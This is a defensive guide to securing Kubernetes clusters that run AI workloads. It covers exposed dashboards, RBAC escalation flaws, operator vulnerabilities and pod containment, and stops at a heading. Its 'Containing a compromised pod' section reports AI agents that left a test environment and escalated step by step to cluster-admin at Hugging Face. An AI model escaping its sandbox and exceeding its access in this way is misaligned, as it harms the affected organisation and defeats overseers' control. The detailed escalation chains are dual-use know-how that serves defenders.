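The Kubernetes API server treats a request without credentials as coming from a user called system:anonymous. Broadcom's *Prevent unauthenticated user from getting version information from the cluster* lists the few paths this user can read, all for health or version information. Kubernetes leaves them open because health checks and its own command-line tool use them, according to *KEP-789*. Google's and Amazon's managed services also accept anonymous requests by default, which Wiz considers harmless on its own in *Cluster anonymous access*.

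Aqua Security's *Kubernetes Exposed* describes two mistakes that give strangers much more access. Some administrators had given the anonymous user an administrator role. Others had run kubectl proxy and set it to accept connections from any address. The proxy forwards requests to the API server with the credentials of the person who started it, so anyone who could reach that computer had the same rights as that person. Several tutorials for Kubernetes Dashboard recommended the command without warning of this risk.

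The kubelet's defaults depend on whether it reads a configuration file. If it starts with command-line options alone, it accepts anonymous requests and allows all of them, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization*. If it reads a configuration file, it rejects anonymous requests and checks with the API server whether each sender has permission, according to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Configuration (v1beta1)*. Administrators should set the anonymous-access and authorization options explicitly.

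Cloud providers restrict access to etcd on managed clusters, according to Microsoft's *Restrict access to etcd*. On other clusters, an attacker normally needs root on the etcd machine to get the certificates required for access (NCC Group's *Post-exploiting a compromised etcd*). But the first examples in Kubernetes' guide start etcd over plain HTTP without certificates, so an administrator who copies only those examples leaves etcd unprotected.

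JupyterHub has the most dangerous default in the table. Its standard installation for Kubernetes lets anyone sign in with any name and password, which JupyterHub's *Authentication and authorization* says is only for initial testing. GESIS's *Deploy a JupyterHub Locally* lists JupyterHub's front end as a load balancer. On a cloud that gives load balancers public addresses, anyone on the internet could therefore sign in to a test installation and use its computing time for free.

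Open OnDemand is safer because no function works without a login (Open OnDemand's *Authentication*). An older release came with a test account and a simple password, so sites that have upgraded over the years should check that this account is gone. They also need recent updates, because versions 4.0.11, 4.1.5 and 4.2.2 each fix two flaws in the portal's file browser. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26002* (2026) rates the first 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but that score assumes an attacker needs no account, which seems doubtful for a portal that requires a login. The second, from May 2026, allowed specially crafted file names to run JavaScript (OSV's *CVE-2026-44371* (2026)).

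Kubernetes Dashboard no longer has anyone to fix its flaws. In *Archiving of Kubernetes Dashboard Project*, Florek (2026) wrote that the project had no active contributors and recommended Headlamp instead. According to Kubernetes, Headlamp relies on each user's Kubernetes permissions, so it doesn't need a powerful account of its own.

### Reachable or usable without credentials

Internet scans find many more Kubernetes services that strangers can reach than services they can use without credentials.

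On 16 May 2022, Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for exposed systems, found 454,729 Kubernetes API servers. Of these, 381,645 (84%) answered a request for their version. Shadowserver (2022) called them "open" but said they were not necessarily vulnerable. By default, Kubernetes lets anyone who can reach the API server see its version, so the 84% figure is a poor measure of how many clusters an attacker could control.

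In 2023, a first search by Aqua Security returned about 3 million hosts, but narrower searches over three months found just over 350 whose API servers gave strangers real access. Attackers had already breached at least 60% of those. These counts don't give a reliable rate, because most of the vulnerable clusters were open for only a few hours and the weekly searches probably missed others.

The pattern is similar for kubelets. Trend Micro's *The Fault in Our Kubelets* reports 243,469 exposed nodes in 2022. When the company's researchers sent anonymous requests, most nodes refused them or couldn't be reached. Almost 3,500 accepted the anonymous user but denied it permission, and a smaller number listed their running pods. The researchers didn't try to run commands on those nodes but thought they probably could have.

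Even a small number of usable servers can expose many credentials. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Unit 42 found 6,400 API servers and 1,030 kubelets on the internet, with 83,902 secret keys inside them.

### The Kubeflow campaign of April 2020

In April 2020, Microsoft's cloud security team noticed the same suspicious container image on tens of Kubernetes clusters. It came from a public repository and ran XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. Most of the clusters ran Kubeflow, and many had a namespace called "anonymous", the default name that Kubeflow suggests to a new user. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* concludes that the attackers entered through Kubeflow's dashboard.

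The dashboard is behind a gateway run by Istio, software that manages network traffic in a cluster. By default, the gateway can be reached only from inside the cluster. Users outside it have to run a port-forward command, which opens a tunnel through the API server. Some users had changed the gateway's type to LoadBalancer, which gave it a public address. Microsoft believed they did this for the convenience of opening the dashboard directly.

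The tunnel was inconvenient, but it protected the dashboard because the API server checks a user's credentials before opening it. On the clusters that the attackers entered, users had removed this check without adding another, so anyone who found the gateway's address could use the dashboard.

Microsoft demonstrated two ways to start a miner through Kubeflow. Kubeflow lets users choose the container image for a new notebook, so an attacker can supply one that contains a miner. An attacker can also open a real notebook and run Python code that creates another container. This works because the notebook's service account could, by default, create containers in its namespace, a permission most notebooks don't need.

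### The campaign of May 2021

A year later, attackers used exposed Kubeflow dashboards again. In late May 2021, TensorFlow pods appeared on many clusters at the same time. In *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*, Weizman (2021) inferred that the attackers had scanned for targets in advance and kept a list.

This time they used Kubeflow Pipelines, which runs a series of steps, each in its own container. One container collected information about the cluster's processors and GPUs. The attackers then started at least two more pods on each cluster, one to mine on the CPU with XMRig and one to mine on the GPU with Ethminer. The campaign was still going on when Weizman described it on 8 June.

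All of these containers used official TensorFlow images from Docker Hub, a public image library. TensorFlow is a common machine-learning library, so its images are normal on a Kubeflow cluster. A monitoring tool that checked only the image would have found nothing wrong, because the miner was in the container's startup command. The GPU version also included the software needed to run programs on NVIDIA GPUs, which saved the attackers work.

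After the first campaign, in 2020, Microsoft advised administrators to allow only trusted images. That would have blocked the unknown image used then, but probably not the official images used in 2021. Weizman therefore told administrators to list all their pods and inspect the startup command of every TensorFlow container.

Installation guides had also made a public gateway look like a normal step. The instructions for Kubeflow 1.2, released between the two campaigns, told users they could add a load balancer when they were ready, but strongly recommended changing the default password. VMware's *Kubeflow Deployment* lists switching to LoadBalancer as one way to open the dashboard. The public documentation for Kubeflow 1.10 still includes a default user name and password, as do CoreWeave's instructions. If a user exposes the gateway without changing that password, the login gives almost no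 protection.

### Mage AI, kagent and other AI applications in 2026

In the Kubeflow campaigns, users had to change a setting to expose the dashboard, but the installer for Mage AI, an open-source program for building data and AI pipelines, exposed the program's web page automatically. In May 2026, Microsoft reported that Mage AI's official Helm chart, a package that installs an application on Kubernetes, created a public load balancer and did not require a login. Visitors could run shell commands from the web page under a service account whose roles effectively made it cluster-admin, able to do anything in the cluster. Attackers were already exploiting this.

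Mage AI turned on authentication by default after Microsoft reported the problem. Microsoft doesn't mention any change to the load balancer or the service account's roles, so administrators should check both, particularly on older installations.

kagent, a framework for running AI agents on Kubernetes, has a safer network default but also lacks a login. One of its agents carries out cluster operations that a user requests in ordinary language. If an administrator makes kagent public, a stranger could ask this agent to deploy a privileged pod or reveal the API keys for the organisation's AI services. The attacker wouldn't even need to know Kubernetes commands. Microsoft describes these attacks as possible and does not report seeing them.

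AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for building groups of agents, has no login by default either, and Microsoft found copies exposed to the internet that showed API keys in plain text. Microsoft also reported that 15% of remote MCP servers, which connect AI agents to tools and data, gave strangers access to sensitive internal systems.

Microsoft attributes more than half of "cloud-native workload exploitations" to misconfigurations. The figure covers attacks that its Defender for Cloud product detected on all kinds of cloud workloads, including AI applications. It doesn't mean that half of AI applications are misconfigured, and it may not apply to GPU clusters or to organisations that don't use the product. Microsoft doesn't give the number of attacks or the period. The figure is still a good reason to check exposed services as well as install updates.

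### Private endpoints

The API server, kubelets and etcd should have no public address. According to Aqua Security, most cloud providers make the API server public by default, so the administrator usually has to choose a private endpoint. Staff can then connect through a VPN or bastion. An outside service that deploys software to the cluster also needs a private route. If that isn't possible, the administrator can keep the public endpoint but allow connections only from that service's addresses.

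A firewall should block the kubelet's port from outside the cluster. To control access from inside the cluster, the administrator should turn off anonymous access to the kubelet and set its authorization mode to Webhook, which makes it check each request with the API server. Kubernetes recommends requiring a client certificate for etcd and giving only the API servers access to it.

### An authenticating proxy

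Unlike control planes, job-submission pages can be public if they have a strong login. Many universities run these pages so that students can work from any browser.

An authenticating proxy receives each request before the application does. If the user hasn't signed in, the proxy sends them to a login service. deployKF, a distribution of Kubeflow, uses OAuth2 Proxy with Dex, a login service that can connect to an organisation's existing accounts. The proxy must be the only route to the application. If the application also has its own load balancer, visitors can bypass the login. The same kind of proxy can protect slurmrestd.

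A login page also has to restrict who can log in. For instance, if JupyterHub uses GitHub for logins, the administrator should allow only chosen users or members of the organisation, since anyone can create a GitHub account. According to JupyterHub's documentation, administrators should also set up HTTPS before they connect an outside login service.

### A policy against public load balancers

A Kubernetes Service gives a group of pods a stable network address. The default type, ClusterIP, is reachable only from inside the cluster, while LoadBalancer normally makes the pods reachable from outside (Huawei Cloud's *Service Type*). A user with permission to edit a Service can therefore expose an application just by changing the type to LoadBalancer.

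Admission control can reject that change. Microsoft suggests restricting public load balancers with Azure Policy, which works with Gatekeeper, an admission-control tool. Such a rule would have blocked the altered Kubeflow gateways and Mage AI's original installation. If the nodes have public addresses, the rule should also cover NodePort, a Service type that opens a port on every node. For approved public load balancers, the loadBalancerSourceRanges setting limits access to listed addresses, as Google Cloud's *LoadBalancer Service parameters* explains.

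Admission control doesn't remove Services that already exist, so the administrator has to look for those separately. Microsoft gives this command for Kubeflow's gateway:

`kubectl get service istio-ingressgateway -n istio-system`

If the gateway's Service type is LoadBalancer and its external address is public, the gateway is exposed. ClusterIP is safer, but another gateway may still forward outside traffic to it. `kubectl get services --all-namespaces` shows the types and addresses of all other Services.

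### Scans from outside

Only a scan from outside the organisation's network can confirm what a stranger can reach. The administrator should scan every public address of the cluster, including any IPv6 addresses, and send a request without credentials to each service that answers. For the API server and kubelets, the HTTP response code shows how serious the exposure is:

| Response | Meaning | What to do |
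| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A firewall blocks the request, or the service is down | Confirm that the service is running, then repeat the scan |
| 401 | The service is reachable but refuses anonymous requests | Block it unless outsiders need it |
| 403 | The service accepts anonymous requests, but this one lacks permission | Block it, and check the anonymous user's roles |
| 200, with only health or version | The API server has its usual default | Block it unless outsiders need it |
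| 200, with a list of pods or secrets | A stranger can use the service | Block it immediately and investigate |

Network owners can also get free daily reports from Shadowserver, but its *Accessible Kubernetes API Server Report* covers only ports 443 and 6443 on IPv4 addresses. In Aqua Security's study, 72% of the exposed hosts used those ports and 19% used others such as 8001 and 8080, so the administrator's own scan should include more ports.

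A daily scan can miss a cluster that is open for only a few hours. Aqua Security's tools recorded data from such clusters, and an attacker's tools could do the same. If a scan or log shows that strangers could read secrets, the administrator should replace those secrets even if the exposure was brief.

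## Granting permissions in Kubernetes

Kubernetes uses role-based access control (RBAC) to limit what users can do after they log in. In 2025, a single RBAC mistake in Red Hat's AI platform let anyone with an ordinary account take over the whole cluster.

### Roles and bindings

An RBAC permission combines a verb with a resource. The verbs get, list and watch read objects, while create, update, patch and delete change them. Resources are kinds of object, such as pods, jobs and Secrets. Some have subresources, which are written after a slash. For example, pods/log means a pod's output.

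A role is a list of permissions. A binding gives a role to subjects, which can be users, groups or service accounts. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, rules can only grant permissions, not deny them. To take a permission away from someone, an administrator therefore has to find every binding that grants it to them.

There are two kinds of role and two kinds of binding:

| Role | Binding | Where the permissions apply |
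| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | RoleBinding | The namespace that contains them |
| ClusterRole | RoleBinding | The binding's namespace |
| ClusterRole | ClusterRoleBinding | Every namespace, and objects outside namespaces, such as nodes |

An administrator can write a ClusterRole once and reuse it for many teams by using a RoleBinding to grant it in each team's namespace. Granting the same ClusterRole across the whole cluster can be dangerous, even if it is harmless within one namespace.

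### A role for submitting training jobs

This role lets data scientists in a vision team run training jobs:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: vision-team
  name: training-user
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch", "create", "delete"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
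```

A RoleBinding in the vision-team namespace gives the role to the team's group. Members can then submit jobs, cancel them and read their output, but the role gives them no access to other namespaces. They can also cancel each other's jobs, because RBAC permissions don't depend on who created an object.

Suppose a researcher wants to debug a stuck job from a shell, and the administrator adds one line to the rules:

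```yaml
- {apiGroups: [""], resources: ["pods/exec"], verbs: ["create"]}
```

A researcher who has the pods/exec permission for a whole namespace can run commands in every pod in it. They could copy a password from a colleague's notebook or alter a training run in progress. An administrator can use the resourceNames setting to limit the permission to named pods. This works for a notebook whose pod keeps its name, but not for training jobs, whose pods usually get a new name for each run.

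### Permissions that allow more than they seem to

Even without the extra line, the role indirectly lets a team member use the permissions of any service account in the namespace. A job creates pods, and whoever writes the job chooses the service account for those pods. They can also give the job access to any Secret in the namespace. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak. Administrators should keep powerful service accounts and other teams' Secrets out of any namespace where users can submit jobs.

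The built-in edit role has the same problem. It doesn't let users change roles, but it lets them read Secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace.

Several other permissions can also lead to wider access:

| Permission | Why it is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| List or watch Secrets | The response includes the contents of the Secrets, not just their names |
| Create pods/exec | The user can run commands in other people's containers, with the data and tokens there |
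| Get nodes/proxy | The user can run commands in any pod on the node |
| Bind or escalate | The user can grant permissions that they don't have |
| Impersonate | The user can act as another user, with that user's permissions |
| Create serviceaccounts/token | The user can issue tokens for existing service accounts |
| Create PersistentVolumes | The user can give a pod access to the node's own files |
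| Patch namespaces | The user may be able to change a label that controls the namespace's security rules |
| Change admission webhooks | The user can read new objects, and in some cases alter them, before Kubernetes stores them |

Many monitoring tools have get permission on nodes/proxy so that they can read metrics from the kubelet. This seemingly read-only permission also lets them send commands to the kubelet over WebSockets. A WebSocket connection opens with a read request, and the kubelet checks only for the get permission. These commands bypass admission control and the audit log. Graham Helton counted 69 affected Helm charts and reported the problem to the Kubernetes project, which closed the report as "working as intended".

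Kubernetes version 1.36 makes a set of narrower permissions permanent (Kubernetes, 2026). A monitoring tool can use nodes/metrics and nodes/stats to read measurements without being able to run commands. Upgrading alone doesn't remove the risk, because existing nodes/proxy permissions still work until an administrator replaces them in each tool's role.

Kubernetes normally stops users from granting permissions they lack. To create or change a role, or a binding that refers to it, a user must already have every permission in the role. The escalate verb removes this check for roles, and the bind verb removes it for bindings. A role that allows every verb on roles includes both.

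The API server refuses to create a ClusterRoleBinding unless the requester has the bind permission on the role being granted or already holds all of that role's permissions. Red Hat's *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains* (2026) overlooks this check when it says that an attacker who took over an operator that can create ClusterRoleBindings could make the operator cluster-admin with one command. The operator's role includes neither bind nor all the permissions of cluster-admin, so the API server would refuse. The role is still dangerous because it lets the operator read every Secret in the cluster, and one of them may contain a more powerful credential.

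### How notebook users could take over OpenShift AI

OpenShift AI is Red Hat's platform for developing and serving models on OpenShift. It can include Kueue, which comes with a ClusterRole, kueue-batch-user-role, that lets users manage jobs and view queues. Kueue's *Setup RBAC* tells administrators to grant this role with a RoleBinding in a team's namespace.

OpenShift AI granted it with a ClusterRoleBinding instead. The binding gave the role to system:authenticated, a built-in group that contains every signed-in user and every service account. Anyone with a notebook could therefore create jobs in any namespace. Red Hat's *Overly Permissive ClusterRole Allows Authenticated Users to Escalate Privileges to Cluster Admin* (2025) explains how an attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2025-10725:

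1. The attacker creates a job in a privileged namespace, such as openshift-apiserver-operator.
2. The job runs under a powerful service account from that namespace.
3. The job sends the account's token to the attacker.
4. The attacker uses the token to take over more powerful accounts, and eventually gains root on the control-plane machines.

Three Red Hat employees found the flaw, which the company disclosed on 29 September 2025. MITRE's *Overly permissive clusterrole* (2025) lists OpenShift AI versions 2.16, 2.19, 2.21, 2.22 and 2.24 as affected, along with versions before 3.0.0 of the operator from Open Data Hub, the related open-source project. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, but it made that assessment only a day after the disclosure.

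Red Hat mainly recommended removing the binding and giving the role only to specific users or groups who need it. Red Hat's *RHSA-2025:16981* (2025) fixes the 2.16 series in version 2.16.3, and the other series have their own updates. Administrators who couldn't update from 2.16 could remove Kueue if they didn't need it. Those on version 2.19 or later could instead change the binding's group to one that didn't exist. Before making that change, they had to mark the binding as unmanaged, because otherwise the OpenShift AI operator would restore it. After updating, they should delete the altered binding.

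Red Hat rated the flaw Important, the second-highest of its four levels, but gave it a CVSS score of 9.9 out of 10. Under Red Hat's *Severity ratings*, a flaw that requires an attacker to sign in cannot be Critical, however much damage it allows. CVSS gives the sign-in requirement much less weight, and without it the score would have been 10.0. The CVSS score is the better guide for a cluster with many notebook users, since an attacker would need only one stolen password to exploit the flaw.

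A similar mistake appeared in another Red Hat product in 2026. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-10840*, OpenShift Pipelines let the system:authenticated group change Kueue's objects. On clusters with Kueue, any signed-in user could change job priorities or delete other tenants' queued work.

Developers may choose the system:authenticated group for convenience, since administrators never have to update it. For example, an undated proposal in Red Hat's issue tracker recommended opening the company's data-science platform to the group, partly to keep customers and reduce support requests. That setting controlled who could use the platform and did not cause either flaw.

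### Why AI clusters have so many powerful operators

AI clusters use operators and similar add-ons to install GPU drivers, share GPUs fairly between teams and start all the pods of a large training job together, because Kubernetes doesn't do these things on its own. Many of these add-ons need access to several namespaces or every node.

| Software | What it does | Why it needs broad permissions |
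| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU operator | Installs drivers and the device plugin | It runs privileged pods on every GPU node |
| Kueue | Holds jobs until GPUs are free | It has to read and change jobs in each team's namespace |
| Volcano | Starts the pods of a job together | It creates pods and assigns them to nodes |
| KubeRay | Runs Ray programs | It creates pods and network services in users' namespaces |
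| Kubeflow | Provides notebooks and pipelines | It creates users' namespaces and their permissions |

A queueing system needs write access as well as read access. Kueue, for example, adds rules to each job about which nodes it can use and creates an object to track the job, according to Red Hat.

An operator that can create pods in every namespace can use any service account in the cluster. Someone who steals the operator's token gets the same power that CVE-2025-10725 gave to notebook users.

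Permissions vary widely between components. *Kubernetes RBAC*, from the machine-learning company Union.ai, lists the permissions its platform needs. The platform's Prometheus operator, which manages monitoring, can do anything to Secrets and pods across the cluster, but the program that collects GPU metrics can only read information about nodes and pods.

Some operators have more access than they need. The operator for AIStore, NVIDIA's storage system for AI data, once had permission to use every verb on every resource, according to RBAC Atlas, a catalogue of permissions in Helm charts. A later chart lists specific permissions instead, yet RBAC Atlas counts five critical bindings in it and two in the earlier one, so the count is a poor measure of risk. The count probably rose because RBAC Atlas counts separately the permissions that a single wildcard used to cover.

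### Operators that reach into other namespaces

An operator can be dangerous even if nobody steals its token. Users give an operator instructions by creating objects in their own namespace, and the operator carries them out with its own permissions. If an object can refer to a resource in another namespace, a user may get the operator to read or change resources that RBAC would not let the user access directly.

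*Breaking the Bulkhead* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies this type of flaw and calls it a cross-namespace reference vulnerability. The results for the 2026 NDSS security conference include the example of Google's El Carro, an operator for Oracle databases. El Carro let users restore a database from a backup in another namespace, so one tenant could obtain another's data.

The researchers collected 2,268 operators written in Go from GitHub. They used CodeQL, a tool that analyzes source code without running it, to trace values that users can set. They counted an operator as potentially vulnerable if such a value could determine which namespace the operator accessed or affect a cluster-wide object.

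Of the operators examined, 318 (14%) were potentially vulnerable. Of these, 196 could access objects in other namespaces, 175 could access cluster-wide objects, and 53 could do both. Secrets were the most common target, and 102 operators could read them across namespaces.

Developers confirmed eight vulnerabilities in six operators from Google, Kong, Metal3, Red Hat, Grafana and NVIDIA. The NVIDIA flaw, CVE-2025-23260, was in the AIStore operator.

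The 14% figure estimates how many operators have suspicious code, not how many an attacker could exploit. A GitHub search can also include abandoned or little-used projects, so the figure doesn't show what share of real clusters is at risk. The confirmed cases are stronger evidence, because they show that well-known vendors made this mistake too.

The researchers published their detection tool, which developers can use to check an operator's source code. They also built an admission check for the six operators. When a user creates an object, the check finds the namespaces and resources the object refers to, queries Kubernetes to determine whether the user could access them directly, and rejects the object if not. It blocked every malicious request in their tests and added an average of 4.1 milliseconds to each request. Each operator needs its own version, but each version took only tens of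 lines of code.

The operators need these permissions for legitimate work, so removing them would not have solved the problem. El Carro has to read backups to restore them, but it failed to check whether the user was allowed to have that particular backup.

### Listing who can do what

A review should start with ClusterRoleBindings, because they apply everywhere. This command lists them with their roles and subjects:

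`kubectl get clusterrolebindings -o wide`

The administrator should look for bindings to the groups system:authenticated, system:unauthenticated and system:serviceaccounts, the last of which contains every service account. Kubernetes creates a few of these bindings to provide basic information, but any others need a good reason. Any service account with cluster-admin also needs a good reason, including the one that Mage AI effectively gave that role by default.

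A second command lists what a particular service account can do in one namespace:

`kubectl auth can-i --list --as=system:serviceaccount:vision-team:default -n vision-team`

The administrator should then trace each important workload to its service account, that account's bindings and the roles they grant. A tool such as kube-linter examines each object separately, so it can miss a dangerous combination. KubiScan, rbac-tool and kubectl-who-can examine relationships between objects on a running cluster. Red Hat recommends kube-chainsaw, which can also check configuration files before deployment, though the recommendation comes from the tool's own developer. The administrator still needs to check the tool's warnings about bindings manually for the `bind` and `escalate` verbs.

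The review should also remove bindings for people who have left. If someone later gets the same username, they inherit the old permissions.

### Removing default tokens

Kubernetes gives service accounts outside the kube-system namespace almost no permissions at first. The risk comes from permissions added later, especially to the account called default, which every pod uses unless its author chooses another. Each program that needs the API should have its own service account, and the default account should have no added permissions.

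Training code that doesn't call the API shouldn't have a token at all. The administrator can set automountServiceAccountToken to false on the default service account, then start a new pod and check that this file doesn't exist:

`/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`

This protects against an attacker who takes over a program in the pod. It doesn't stop a malicious user who can create pods, because a pod's own setting overrides the service account's.

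Attackers used that kind of access against a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025, according to Unit 42. They took over a developer's computer and used the developer's cloud session to start a pod in the production cluster. The pod exposed the token of a service account that automation software used to manage the cluster. The attackers used the account's broad permissions to list Secrets and install a backdoor in another pod. They then reached the exchange's financial systems and stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Turning off default tokens would probably not have stopped them, but narrower permissions for the automation account could have limited the damage.

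### Narrowing operators' permissions

If an operator works only in certain namespaces, the administrator can replace its ClusterRoleBinding with a RoleBinding in each of them. The operator's settings should list the same namespaces, or it may keep trying to watch the whole cluster and fail. A RoleBinding can't grant permissions on cluster-wide objects such as nodes, so the GPU operator will always need some cluster-wide access.

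For those objects, resourceNames can limit an operator to the ones it owns. Red Hat's *修正された問題*, a list of fixed issues in Japanese, describes this restriction in the company's build of Kueue, which can now change only its own admission webhooks. Red Hat also removed Kueue's cluster-wide access to Secrets, because a role in Kueue's own namespace already provided the access it needed.

Ordinary users shouldn't be able to create pods in an operator's namespace. Administrators should also check that an upgrade hasn't restored permissions they removed.

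### Replacing permanent administrator rights

Administrators should use an ordinary account for daily work and cluster-admin only when a task requires it. The Kubernetes documentation suggests giving the ordinary account permission to impersonate a more powerful one. This prevents accidental changes, because the administrator has to request the extra power for each command. It gives little protection against theft, since anyone who steals the ordinary account can impersonate the powerful one.

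Temporary access to a powerful role is safer than permanent access, but RBAC bindings have no expiry date. A site can instead bind the role to a group in its login service and add administrators to that group for a few hours at a time. Administrators should sign in with a second factor before they join the group.

No one should use the system:masters group for routine work. Its members bypass all RBAC checks, so deleting role bindings doesn't remove their access. A shared credential at Hugging Face was bound to this group. A site may still need one such credential for emergencies, but should keep it offline and investigate every use.

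### When tighter permissions break machine-learning tools

Notebooks and distributed training programs often start other pods, which they can't do without their tokens. Administrators usually give them a dedicated service account that can create only the objects they need in the team's namespace. An account that can create pods can also gain access to the other service accounts in its namespace, so none of those should be more powerful.

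Another common problem is that users lack permission to create new types of object. Red Hat's *Cannot create CRD Pipelines* records that ordinary users couldn't create machine-learning pipelines until developers added the permission to the built-in admin and edit roles. Kubernetes supports this through aggregation, which combines several ClusterRoles into one. Jia notes that without aggregation, teams often resort to overly broad ClusterRoles. But adding a permission to the edit role gives it to everyone with that role, so a separate role is better if only a few people need it.

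Some missing permissions are deliberate. In Red Hat's *kueue-batch-admin-role is missing permissions*, a user reported that Kueue's administrator role couldn't create or label namespaces. Red Hat closed the report as "Not a Bug". A queue administrator doesn't need these permissions every day, and changing a namespace's labels can weaken its security rules. A cluster administrator can create and label the namespaces in advance.

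Teams may also want to share one Secret, such as a password for a model registry, between several namespaces. An operator that reads the Secret across namespaces is convenient but can introduce the flaw that Chen and colleagues found. Copying the Secret into each namespace is safer, but someone must then update every copy when the password changes.

To find out which permissions a tool needs, an administrator can run it on a test cluster with a minimal role. At log level 5, the API server records each request that RBAC refuses. The administrator can then add the missing permissions one at a time instead of granting cluster-admin to make the errors stop. The test should include rare tasks, such as recovering from a failed node, because a tool may need extra permissions for them.

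## Containing a compromised pod

In July 2026, intruders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, went from one data-processing pod to cluster-admin on several clusters in about 13 hours. The intruders were OpenAI's AI agents, which had left a test environment. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company was unusually frank about its mistakes, so readers can identify the missing control at each step.

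### From one pod to several clusters

The pod processed user-uploaded datasets. Each dataset has a configuration file that specifies where a loader should find the data. The agents uploaded a configuration that pointed to files on the pod itself, and the loader returned the pod's environment variables, including AWS keys and a database password. The loader's list of permitted web addresses didn't cover local files. Another configuration contained a template that the loader executed, which let the agents run Python code in the pod.

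Most of the spread happened on Saturday 11 July. Everywan's *136 keys in one object* gives the times in UTC:

1. At 10:10, the agents read the pod's service account token, which Kubernetes provides by default.
2. By 17:33, they had the node's AWS credentials. They got these from the cloud's metadata service, which pods could reach.
3. They used the credentials to sign in to the Kubernetes API as the node, and then requested tokens for a storage driver's service accounts.
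4. The driver's role allowed it to create pods in any namespace, and no admission rule rejected privileged pods. At 19:53, the agents created a privileged pod with access to the node's files and gained root on the node. They eventually controlled eleven nodes.
5. Between 20:23 and 21:32, they read the cluster's Secrets. One of these held 136 keys.
6. One key belonged to a service that connected to Hugging Face's internal clusters. The company used the same credential for many clusters and had bound it to system:masters. At 22:43, the agents used it to become cluster-admin on two clusters within one second, and they went on to reach most of the others.

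The agents took almost ten hours to get from the pod's token to root on a node, but less than three more to reach other clusters. Controls on the early steps would therefore have given the defenders the most time.

### Metadata access and workload identity

A cloud machine can get its own temporary credentials from a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254. The node needs these credentials, but most pods don't. At Hugging Face, the node's credentials gave the agents more access than the pod's own identity did and also worked from outside the company's network.

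Hugging Face now blocks metadata access for its pods. On AWS, an administrator can require version 2 of the metadata service and set its hop limit to 1, so the service's reply expires before it reaches an ordinary pod. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* warns that pods on the node's own network can still reach the service. Some system software needs metadata access. Amazon's EBS storage driver can get most of what it needs from the Kubernetes API instead, but at least one of its features requires the metadata service. Administrators should try the change on a test cluster, then confirm from a temporary pod that the metadata service is unreachable.

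A pod that needs cloud storage can use workload identity, which ties its service account to a dedicated cloud role. The pod exchanges its Kubernetes token for temporary cloud credentials with only that role's permissions. An attacker in the pod can still use the role, but won't find a permanent AWS key in the environment variables. On Google's managed Kubernetes, workload identity uses the metadata address, so administrators should turn on the feature instead of blocking the address.

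### Tokens for other pods on the node

A kubelet needs tokens for the pods on its node, so Kubernetes lets a node request them. Anyone who can pose as the node can request them too. The NodeRestriction check limits a node to tokens for its own pods, but this does little to protect a storage driver's token, because such drivers normally run a pod on every node.

Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has also limited which services ("audiences") a node can request tokens for. According to trackr.live, this very likely would not have stopped the agents, because almost every pod already has a token for the API server.

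A narrower role for the storage driver would have worked better. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, advises that such a role should never allow pod creation across the cluster. An administrator can check this with the following command, after filling in the account's namespace and name:

`kubectl auth can-i create pods --as=system:serviceaccount:NAMESPACE:NAME -A`

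The answer should be "no" for any service account with a pod on every node, because an attacker who takes over any node can get that account's token.

### Admission rules against privileged pods

The Pod Security Standards are three sets of rules that come with Kubernetes:

| Level | What it forbids | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privileged | Nothing | GPU drivers, storage and network software |
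| Baseline | Privileged containers, use of the node's files, network or process list, and most extra root powers | Training jobs and notebooks |
| Restricted | All of that, plus running as root or gaining privileges later | Pods that process outside data |

The administrator chooses a level by putting a label on each namespace. Unless the administrator has changed the default, a namespace without a label allows everything. This command applies the strictest level to a namespace for dataset workers:

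`kubectl label namespace dataset-workers pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=restricted`

With `--dry-run=server`, the command changes nothing and only warns about running pods that break the rules. Even without that option, it doesn't stop those pods, so the administrator has to replace them.

Baseline would have rejected the agents' privileged pod in any namespace with that label. But the storage driver's token worked in every namespace, and a GPU cluster always has a few that must allow privileged pods, so the agents could have tried one of those next.

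Exempt namespaces therefore need a second rule that checks who is creating the pod. Node software usually runs as a DaemonSet, for which a Kubernetes controller creates a copy of a pod on each node. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which is Kubernetes' built-in way to define custom rules, can accept privileged pods from that controller and reject one that the storage driver's account creates directly. Some operators create short-lived test pods directly, so the administrator should log violations for a while before enforcing the rule.

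### GPU workloads that need host access

An ordinary training job can run under Baseline, because the kubelet and device plugin give it its GPUs without a privileged container. These workloads may fail:

| Workload | Host access it uses | How to handle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU operator | Privileged containers and the node's files | Give it its own namespace at the Privileged level, where users can't create pods |
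| Storage and network drivers | Privileged containers, the node's files and sometimes its network | Use a similar namespace, with narrow roles for the drivers |
| Node monitoring | The node's files, and often its network and process list | Use a separate namespace and make the file access read-only |
| Training over InfiniBand | The power to lock memory, and in some setups the node's network | Raise the memory-lock limit in the container software and supply the network device through a plugin |
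| PyTorch jobs with many data loaders | The node's shared memory, in some job templates | Use a memory-backed emptyDir volume, which Baseline allows |
| Jobs that read data from a node's disk | A direct mount of the node's files | Have an administrator create a PersistentVolume for that directory |

A namespace label can't grant only one of these permissions. If an InfiniBand job only needs permission to lock memory, the administrator can put it in a namespace at the Privileged level and use a custom admission policy to forbid the others. Where possible, it's safer to change the job so that it doesn't need the permission, since other people will probably copy an exception into their own job templates.

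### Default-deny network policy

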